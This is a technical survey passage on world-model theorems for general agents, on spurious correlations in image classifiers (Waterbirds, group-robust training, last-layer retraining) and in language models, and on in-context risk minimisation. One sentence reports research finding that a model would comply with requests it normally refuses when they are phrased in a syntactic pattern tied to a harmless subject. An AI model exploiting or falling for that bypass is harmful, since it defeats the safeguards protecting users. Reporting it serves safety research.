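*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals and keeps the environment fixed. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P_{ss′}(a), and every state is reachable from every other. These transition probabilities are a world model in the sense that they can be used to predict what follows an action.

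A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals join simple ones in sequence, or offer alternatives with "or". The *depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if it achieves every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The theorem states that the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

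|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof extracts the estimate with either-or goals. Imagine a robot in front of a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- press a green button first, then push the door 100 times and have it open at most k times;
- press a red button first, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times.

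The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so its best choice is to press the button for the likelier result. There is a 46% chance that the door opens at most 29 times and a 55% chance that it opens at most 30 times. A perfect robot therefore presses red for every k up to 29 and green from k = 30. This gives an estimate of (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295, close to the true 0.3.

A robot with a failure rate of 10% would have to switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button at 29 or 30 would lower its chance of success by more than a tenth of the best possible chance. With a failure rate of 50%, it could first press green anywhere from 28 to 32, which would give an estimate between 0.275 and 0.315. A goal with a hundred pushes has a depth of 201, since each push counts as two steps and the button as one. The formula allows an error of 0.065 at that depth, which is larger than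 the actual error in this case.

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.100 |
| 5,001 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

Greater depth can thus make up for lower reliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must encode the probability about as precisely as a much more reliable agent on goals of depth 51.

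For rare events, the permitted error can exceed the probability itself. Suppose the door has a 1% chance of jamming. At depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is 0.021, about twice that probability, so the agent could treat jamming as impossible and still meet the condition. At depth 501 the permitted error is 0.007, so the agent would have to allow for jamming but might badly misjudge how often it happens. A rare event can still matter a great deal, for instance if the jammed door is a fire exit.

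Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no such model, because they only have to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. Suppose two switches each light a lamp at the next step with the same probability. Pressing either one is the best choice whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the probability can't be inferred from the choice. Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that no procedure can derive any bound on the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at next-step goals.

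They tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. Increasing the depth beyond 100 barely reduced the error, presumably because most of what remained was in what the agents had learned.

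All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked because they did well on average. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, but the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that an agent built without one will develop one.

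### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof requires an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin between the two buttons for every k would achieve at least half the best possible chance each time, and nothing about the door could be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also looser. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 250 attempts (depth 501), the permitted error is 0.046 instead of 0.033.

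The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After pressing a button, the robot can wander at random and will sooner or later push the door the required number of times, without knowing that it has done so. It needs knowledge only to choose which button to press. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, the theorem would fail, because an agent that can't tell any states apart could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. The extension therefore reveals little about how agents cope with incomplete information in practice.

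Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, and that an agent needs to be good at far fewer of them than the theorem originally required. In the example with the door, the robot could choose between one opening and s failures in a row. The chance of an opening is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343, and the chance of four is 0.240, so a perfect robot chooses the failures when s is 3 and the opening when s is 4. From these two choices alone, an outsider can calculate that the door opens on between 27.6% and 31.8% of pushes.

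### Why new environments demand more than new goals

An agent needs different knowledge to handle a new goal than to handle a new environment. Suppose an agent moves around a city where, at each moment, rain makes people open umbrellas. To reach any goal, such as arriving at the station while it is dry, the agent only needs to predict the combinations of rain and umbrellas that will follow each action. It doesn't need to know whether rain causes the umbrellas or the umbrellas cause rain, because both accounts can lead to the same predictions.

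Now suppose the city bans umbrellas. An agent that had the causal direction backwards would expect dry weather. Richens and colleagues combine the two theorems to generalize this point. The transition probabilities are enough to plan perfectly for any goal, but they usually fit either causal direction between two variables that change at the same moment. An agent needs the right direction to cope with interventions on those variables. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

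Transition probabilities do contain some causal knowledge, since the agent's own actions are interventions. If one of its actions opened all the umbrellas in the city, an accurate model would predict no change in the rain. The actions available to the agent therefore partly determine what it can learn to predict about causes.

### Brooks's objection and the good regulator theorem

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991, in *Intelligence without representation*, that "the world is its own best model". A robot that can look at a door at any time doesn't need to store a description of it, and Brooks thought that all intelligent behaviour could arise from such loops of perception and action. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents without explicit models have since learned to handle a wide range of tasks, but argue that these agents cannot become general without learning a model implicitly.

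Their proof helps to clarify the disagreement. The robot with the two buttons sees the complete state of its world at every step, which is all that Brooks's argument requires. But it has to choose a button before the first push, and it can't learn by looking at the door whether 100 pushes are likely to open it more than 30 times. An agent can observe the present state, but its predictions have to come from somewhere else. Brooks's position is stronger where mistakes do little harm. If the robot could start again after every failure, it could manage with much less knowledge.

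An older theorem, published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970, is weaker than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within bounds, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that under strong assumptions the best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and this fixed response counts as the "model", so even a device that responds to every state identically would qualify.

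Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and that artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove a replacement theorem that covers every regulator in a simple deterministic setting. Whenever a device keeps things within bounds, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about which states of the environment are possible, and these beliefs change consistently as the device receives new input.

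This result is so general that the model may be trivial. If a room stays between 19 and 25 °C whatever the heating does, a heater stuck on "off" is a good regulator, and an observer can attribute to it the permanent belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and stress that the beliefs depend partly on the observer, so another observer could attribute different ones to the same device.

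The stuck heater would fail the test of Richens and colleagues because it can't pursue different goals. Their theorem relies on the variety of goals. One choice shows only that one result is at least roughly as likely as another, but a hundred related choices let an observer estimate a probability. That probability is a fact about the environment, so the observer can check the estimate and is not free to reinterpret it.

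### How much competence the theorems assume

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a large class of agents cannot guarantee performance on every goal up to a great depth. These agents follow fixed rules based only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is less than perfect, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a deep enough goal on which it fails more often. The reason may be that small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 99% as good as possible at one stage of a task is only about 5% as good as possible at 300 such stages in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

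This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it weakens one reading of the table above, in which the model becomes arbitrarily accurate as depth grows and the failure rate stays the same. In practice, the failure rate will usually rise with depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. If the agent does well on a family of goals that depend only on that transition, its choices determine the probability with an error of at most

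1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

for failure rates below one half. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.043 at depth 51, compared with 0.105 from the earlier formula. At depth 5,001 it is 0.031, compared with 0.011, because the second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. The new guarantee is therefore better for short goals, and it allows an agent to be ignorant of parts of the world that its tasks never involve. However, the procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it. It can confirm what an agent knows about a familiar environment but can't be used to explore an unfamiliar one.

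None of these theorems shows that an agent *uses* a model. Suppose someone who knew the door's probabilities wrote down the right button for every k, and the robot looked up the answer. Its choices would switch at 30 and reveal the 0.3, although it never predicted anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not plan with the model encoded in its choices. A table covering every goal would be impossibly large in any rich environment, so a capable agent probably has to compute its answers. But this is only a plausibility argument, and finding out whether a particular network uses a model requires examining its internals.

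The theorems also do not show whether training produces such agents. They prove that an agent without the right knowledge must fail somewhere, but the failure may occur in situations that training never includes, or includes as rarely as the exceptions in the XOR problem.

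## Experiments that plant misleading cues in training data

Experimenters make a cue agree with the label in most of the training examples, either by adding something to the pictures or by choosing which pictures to include. They then test the system on pictures where this agreement no longer holds and measure how far accuracy drops. The advantage over ordinary data is that experimenters know which feature is stable and can change the strength of the cue while leaving the rest alone.

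In most of the experiments below, unlike in Coloured MNIST, the real feature correctly predicts the label for all or nearly all training examples, so a network could do very well without the cue.

### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test is *Waterbirds*, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built from two existing collections of photographs. They cut birds out of their original pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In training, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the size of each group:

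| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A program that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every bird in the two small groups. In the test images, half of the birds of each kind appear on each background.

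Sagawa and colleagues took a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs and trained it further on Waterbirds with the standard method. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The low score barely affects the average because each group is weighted by its share of the training images. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

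The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had evidently memorised many of the exceptions by details that didn't help it classify new images. So a low training error in every group doesn't show that a network has learned the stable feature.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied how often the background matched the bird. They also tested the networks on the same birds against plain grey:

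| Training images | Worst group, test with backgrounds | Worst group, test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with no mismatched examples did very badly on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds. When the background was removed, though, it recognised birds almost as well as the other networks. It had learned what the birds look like but relied on the background when the two conflicted.

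The network in the last row, trained on grey, could not learn to link backgrounds with birds during this training, yet it scored only 75.2% when backgrounds appeared. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from unfamiliar clutter as well as from a learned shortcut. The fairer comparison is with the network in the first row, which was trained with many backgrounds that carried no information about the birds. Compared with that network, accuracy was 18 points lower after training with a 95% match and 53 points lower with a perfect match.

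Either the bird or the background can mislead a network about the other, so the errors don't simply reflect a preference for backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when bird and background matched in 95% of training images and 36.1% when they always matched, similar to the results for the original task.

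### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues' remedy changes what training minimises. *Group-robust training* (their name is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO) replaces the average error over all examples with the average error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, g for a group, n_g for the number of training examples in it, and the sum runs over those examples. In practice the method gives each group an importance q_g, with the four adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

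1. Take a training example and compute the network's loss ℓ on it.
2. Multiply the importance of that example's group by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescale so that the four still add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's importance.

With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's importance by 22% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%. Therefore, groups on which the network keeps failing come to dominate training.

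On its own, this did little on two of the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues tried. A large network can fit every training example, and then the loss is close to zero in every group and there is no worst group to work on. They had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. On Waterbirds the worst-group test accuracies were:

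| Setting | Ordinary training | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 300 passes through the data | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| A single pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found in a search | 63.7% | 91.4% |

The penalty made ordinary training much worse. A network that can't fit every example has to make some errors, and minimising the average loss puts them in the smallest groups, where they raise the average least. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training got only 35.7% of its worst group right even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group-robust training.

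The last row also includes a correction for group size. Small groups tend to do worse in testing than in training, so the method adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by trial. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Accuracy in the worst group rose by almost 28 points, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. The fall is expected because the background is informative when the test data resemble the training data. A simpler method, drawing examples from each group equally often, achieved much of the gain, with 88.0% accuracy in the worst group.

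Group-robust training requires a group label for every training image, though not for test images. On Waterbirds, that means labelling the background as well as the bird. The group labels can be somewhat wrong, but someone still has to suspect roughly what the misleading cue is. In the celebrity photographs, where hair colour is the label and sex is the misleading cue, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the labels for sex and instead supplied labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when sex was labelled and 37.8% with ordinary training.

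### Retraining only the last layer

If a network already knows what birds look like, retraining all of it seems wasteful. The last layer of a classifier takes the features that the earlier layers have computed and adds them up with a weight for each. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, *last-layer retraining*, leaves the features alone and changes only these weights:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, with no group labels.
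2. Take a separate, smaller set of images with group labels. Keep all the images of the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others, so that the background no longer says anything about the bird.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to the balanced images, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat the fit with ten different random selections and average the weights.

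On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of group-robust training, but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the celebrity photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. The second stage takes minutes, even for large networks.

The method needs far fewer group labels, but the labelled images have to come from a suitable set. Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation images, which researchers normally reserve for choosing settings. Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, had split each type of bird in its validation set evenly between the two backgrounds. They point out that in a typical application, a validation set would be as skewed as the training set.

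Two later methods do without group labels in the retraining. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu gives more weight to the examples that the first network predicts poorly, on the assumption that many of these are the exceptions. This seems reasonable for Waterbirds, though a mislabeled image would also get extra weight. In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that retraining can work surprisingly well without group labels, and that balancing the classes alone sometimes gives a significant gain. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in Waterbirds, so balancing the classes gives waterbirds on land more weight.

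The Waterbirds networks had a head start in learning the right features, because they had already been trained on ordinary photographs, which included birds. To test how well networks learn those features without this head start, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on *Dominoes*, pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half determines the label, and the top half matches that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

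When the halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on mismatched pictures. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy when the bottom half was a digit or a piece of clothing, though not when it was a car or a truck. A control weakens the evidence that the networks had already learned the bottom half. Networks trained on the top half alone reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles after the same retraining, because their features for telling 0 from 1 happened to be good enough for much of the other task. With a perfect correlation, only the digit version clearly beat this control, with 99% accuracy, but all three versions did at correlations of 95% and 99%.

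So a few exceptions were enough for these networks to learn features of the harder cue, even when they relied mostly on the easy cue for their answers. This result is more encouraging than the XOR theorem, but the theorem covers only very rare exceptions and a much simpler network.

### Where in the network the shortcut arises

Last-layer retraining might suggest that the shortcut sits in the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this by training pairs of networks side by side. One network in each pair trained on clean pictures of birds with random backgrounds, and the other trained on the same birds with 127 of every 128 pictures changed so that the background matched the bird. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and had the pair share some of the blocks, so that one part of a network learned from clean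 pictures and the rest from skewed ones.

For ResNet-18, a common network with 18 layers, the error on clean Waterbirds pictures was 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. The swaps show where the difference of 16 points comes from:

- When the first five blocks learned from clean pictures and only the last layer learned from skewed ones, less than 1% of the increase remained. A last layer hardly picks up the shortcut if the features beneath it come from clean data.
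- When the first five blocks learned from skewed pictures and only the last layer learned from clean ones, about a third of the increase remained. A good last layer can repair most of the damage but not all of it.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the shortcut is spread across the network's blocks. The earlier blocks mostly make the misleading cue available ("encoding"), and the later blocks mostly stop using the real cue ("forgetting"). On Waterbirds, the last layer accounted for 67 to 80% of the forgetting and less than 1% of the encoding in the four network designs they tried.

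Kirichenko and colleagues attributed the problem to the weights the last layer gives to the features, not to the features themselves. The swaps support changing those weights as a repair, but the weights don't fully explain where the shortcut comes from. Training on skewed data had also changed the features in ways that made the shortcut more likely.

Where a network encodes a cue also depends on the cue. Networks encoded a digit stamped in the corner of a picture in relatively early layers, but they encoded a person's sex, which takes many facial details to recognise, mostly in the last block before the final layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore doubt that any general rule about which layers to retrain will work across datasets and network designs.

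### Texture and shape

Researchers can also make two natural features conflict instead of planting a cue. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People usually identified the pictures by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, tended to identify them by texture.

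*Shape bias* is the share of these pictures on which the answer follows the shape. Kirichenko and colleagues give figures for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, after different kinds of training. "Stylised" photographs are copies of the ImageNet pictures with the original textures removed:

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 21.4% | 76.0% |
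| Stylised photographs | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained on stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Both, then ordinary again | 20.5% | 76.8% |

Texture is a useful cue in ordinary photographs, and the network that mostly ignored it lost almost 16 points on them. Retraining the last layer changed shape bias much less than training the whole network on stylised pictures did, so in this case the features did limit what retraining could achieve.

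The bottom row casts doubt on shape bias as a target. This network was the most inclined to follow texture, but it beat the ordinary one on photographs, on artistic renditions of the same objects (25.6% against 23.8%) and on corrupted photographs (42.3% against 39.8%). Learning from stylised pictures seems to have improved its features, even though it still followed texture when shape and texture conflicted. A test that forces a choice between two cues measures which one a network follows, but the network may also have learned the other well.

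### Do the remedies hold up?

The early results came from datasets with a fair number of exceptions, at least in the validation set. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group-robust training and last-layer retraining under harsher conditions. They used five image collections, including faces, tissue samples and synthetic squares, and made two versions of most of them, giving nine datasets in total. Eight of the nine had only 800 training and 200 validation images, which left each small group with 8 images for training and 2 for validation. Waterbirds was not among them.

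Averaged over the nine datasets, with correct group labels, the results were:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Mean accuracy of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22% | 65% |
| Last-layer retraining | 36% | 69% |
| Group-robust training | 48% | 71% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 63% | 84% |

Both older methods still helped on average, but much less than on Waterbirds. On most datasets, last-layer retraining had only 32 balanced images. These came from the training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. On the one dataset with 93 images per group, pictures of ovarian follicles, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8% and did better than any other. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended images that the network has not trained on, and Delzer and Bender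 acknowledge that using training images probably made the method less effective. They also applied group-robust training to networks that had already learned the shortcut, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start. The study is therefore better evidence about how these methods perform when data are scarce than about whether the original results were right.

The most successful method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, addresses the shortage of exceptions by making new ones. A generator alters each picture just enough to change the network's classification, and a teacher checks whether the picture really belongs to the new class. If a bolder watermark makes the network classify a face as smiling when it isn't, the teacher rejects the new class, and the altered picture joins the training set with its old label. But Bender is one of the method's inventors, and the teacher in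 these experiments, standing in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data for the same task. This gave the method clean information that the others lacked. Even so, on one set of tissue images the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Choosing the settings turned out to be as hard as correcting the network. With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network that is right half the time has a one in four chance of a perfect score. Someone who tries hundreds of settings will find many that look excellent only because they fit the validation images by chance.

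This problem had already appeared in *DomainBed*, a 2021 benchmark for a harder task. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed invariant risk minimisation, created it. A network trains on several environments, such as photographs, and is then tested on a new one, such as drawings. When every method used the same network and tuning budget, none clearly beat ordinary training.

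The 2025 and 2026 studies described here address an easier problem, so they don't overturn that finding. In Waterbirds and in Delzer and Bender's datasets, every group in the test also appears in training, if only a few times, and most of the methods use information about which examples are the exceptions. In DomainBed, the test environment never appears in training. Delzer and Bender describe results on the later benchmarks as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods. It seems that the remedies work when someone can name the cue and supply enough exceptions to it, and that there is little evidence of a dependable gain without either.

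### Misleading cues in language models

Text also contains shortcuts. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so these words predict the label "contradiction". Sagawa and colleagues selected this cue, which nobody had planted, because earlier researchers had noticed it.

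Ordinary training of BERT, a language model from 2018, gave an average accuracy of 82.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%. Group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, and Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining raised it to 74.7%. Drawing equally from each group had worked well on the Waterbirds pictures, but on these sentences it gave only 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to overemphasising the rare group at the expense of others.

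Unlike BERT, which chooses among fixed labels, current language models write free text and go through *post-training*, which teaches them to follow instructions. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh and colleagues planted cues in this stage at levels of 10% and 90% and compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, direct preference optimisation uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation uses single answers marked as good or bad.

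More spurious data often made the models worse, but not always. The two methods that learn from preferences held up relatively well in mathematical reasoning, whereas imitation did better on tasks with a lot of context, such as answering questions about a document. No method was best on every task, just as with images, where the ranking of remedies changes from one dataset to the next.

A misleading cue can also be grammatical. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib and colleagues studied what happens when training questions on one subject tend to share a sentence structure. If most geography questions have the same sequence of adverb, verb and noun, a model may treat that sequence as a sign of geography and answer a meaningless string of words in the same pattern with the name of a country. They produced the effect by training models on synthetic data, and also found signs of it in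 existing models, including GPT-4o. In some cases, a model complied with a request it would normally refuse when the request was phrased in a sentence structure associated with a harmless subject.

A misleading cue in sentence structure is harder to fix than one in an image's background. A bird can be photographed without a lake, but every sentence has some structure. That structure often carries meaning, so a model that ignored it would not understand the question.

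### Cues that nobody planted

Group-robust training and last-layer retraining both require a list of groups, so someone must first guess what the cue is. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically using spectral relevance analysis. This method computes a heatmap for each picture showing which parts most influenced the network's answer, then clusters similar heatmaps. Pictures on which the network used the shortcut should end up in one cluster and the rest in another.

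The tool worked reliably only on the synthetic squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background. On the tissue samples, the planted cue was a tint that differed between two hospitals, but the tool instead picked out a handful of pictures with a black bar across them, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. On the celebrity photographs, where the cue was meant to be sex, it often grouped people by the colour of the wall behind them. The black bars and wall colours both look like real cues that the experimenters created by accident when they selected their images. Delzer and Bender couldn't measure how much either cue mattered, because nobody had labelled the pictures for black bars or walls.

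A basic limit of planted cues is that the test pictures break only the link between the label and the planted cue. A network could score 92% on the worst group of Waterbirds and still depend on, say, the lighting in the original photographs of gulls. The score would not reveal this unless the lighting also differed between the test groups.

Each yes-or-no cue added to the list doubles the number of groups, so the data soon run short. Two classes and ten such cues make 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups, with little more than two Waterbirds images each on average. Most groups would have none, because the images are spread so unevenly. The experimenter also decides how strong the planted cue is and how easy it is to see. The experiments can therefore show that a network *will* take a shortcut of a given strength, but not how many such shortcuts ordinary data contain.

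Researchers can avoid this problem by testing whether a model correctly answers slightly different forms of the same question, instead of looking for particular cues. For example, a model might answer 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but get all five close variants right for only 86% of them.

A drop of this size might come from shortcuts, if a variant removes a cue that the model was using, or from random slips. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt would get five in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), even if it relied on no misleading cue. Comparing repeats of the same version with variants would distinguish the two explanations. If a model answers one version correctly ten times out of ten and a close variant wrongly every time, its answers must depend on something that differs between the versions.

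## Experiments that give machines information about context

Group-robust training and last-layer retraining are both meant to stop a network from relying on the background to classify birds. This makes sense if nobody knows how backgrounds will relate to the kind of bird in the next dataset. But an unstable cue can still be useful if the model also receives information about which environment the data came from, just as temperature is a fairly good predictor of how crowded a café will be for someone who also knows the city and the month.

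Researchers disagree about how to handle such cues. Some methods, such as invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation, look for features that relate to the outcome in the same way in every environment and discard the rest. Others keep the unstable features and give the model information about its environment, so that it can use them differently in different places. An early example is *marginal transfer learning*, from 2011, in which the model receives the current input together with a summary of other inputs from the same environment, typically an average of their features. These other inputs need no labels, so a hospital could use its many scans that no doctor has yet diagnosed.

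Discarding information can reduce accuracy. A program that uses only shape can't exceed 75% accuracy on Coloured MNIST, even in the environment where colour alone would give 90%. But using information about the environment is risky, because a model that misidentifies a new environment may do worse than one that ignores that information.

### Learning to read the environment

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, side with the second school but object that an average loses detail. For instance, to count how many earlier inputs are larger than the current one, a model that sees only averages would need about as many averages as there are earlier inputs. They prefer to let the model see every earlier input, as language models can. A language model that reads "France-Paris Italy-Rome Spain-" will continue with "Madrid" without being told that the task is to name capitals.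 This is *in-context learning*, in which a model adapts to a task using its current input, without changing its weights.

Their method, *in-context risk minimisation*, trains an image classifier in a similar way:

1. Pick one training environment at random, such as one person's handwriting, and draw a sequence of examples from it.
2. Have the model predict each label from the current image and all the images before it. The model never receives the earlier labels as input.
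3. Adjust the weights to reduce the total error over the sequence, then repeat with another environment.
4. In the test, feed in images from a new environment one at a time. Each image becomes context for the next, and the weights stay fixed.

With no earlier images, the best such model is the best predictor for the pooled data. As the context grows, its error approaches that of the best predictor for the current environment. Gupta and colleagues prove this for training environments, assuming the earlier inputs eventually reveal whatever matters about the environment.

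### A stable coefficient that ordinary training misses

Context can also uncover a stable relation. In a linear example from Gupta and colleagues, the outcome is

y = α·x₁ + β·μ₂ᵉ + ε,

where x₁ is a feature of the individual case, μ₂ᵉ is the average of a second feature x₂ in environment e, and ε is noise. The weights α and β are the same everywhere.

Suppose y is the rent of a flat, x₁ is its size compared with the local average, and x₂ is the tenant's wage. The rent depends on the average wage in the city but not on what this particular tenant earns. Ordinary training sees only x₁ and x₂, so it uses the tenant's wage as a stand-in for the city's average. Better-paid tenants also tend to live in larger flats, so the wage takes over part of the credit that belongs to size. The weight on size becomes

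α − βσ₁₂δ / (σ₁²(σ₂² + δ) − σ₁₂²),

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of size and wage within a city, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and δ is the average of (μ₂ᵉ)² over the training cities.

Suppose α and β are both 1, both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5, and there are two cities, one with an average wage 2 units above the overall mean and the other 2 units below. Then δ is 4, and ordinary training gives size a weight of 0.58 instead of 1 and the tenant's wage a weight of 0.84 instead of 0. The resulting model's average squared error, excluding noise, is 0.63. In a new city where flat sizes have a variance of 100 and everything else is the same, the error rises to about 18.

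A model that also receives the city's averages learns the correct weights, and noise is the only remaining source of error. If the model has no context yet and uses zero as the average wage, its error is 4, however much the sizes vary. Gupta and colleagues simplify the problem by supplying the averages directly, whereas a real model would have to estimate them from earlier inputs.

This example narrows the disagreement between the two schools. The tenant's wage has no stable relation to rent, but the rule that predicts rent from size and the city's average wage is the same in every city. Adding context can therefore reveal an invariant predictor that could not be found by selecting among the original features.

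### Did the context cause the gains?

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four image collections, in which the environments were writers, angles of rotation, hospitals and kinds of distortion. They compared it with ordinary training and with adaptive risk minimisation, a marginal transfer method. As a control, they trained a version of their own method on sequences that mixed images from all environments. The average test accuracies were:

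| Images | Ordinary training | Marginal transfer, 100 context images | In-context, no context images | In-context, 100 context images | Mixed training sequences, 100 context images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 79.3% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Tissue samples | 68.6% | 59.7% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Distorted photographs | 31.8% | 31.0% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

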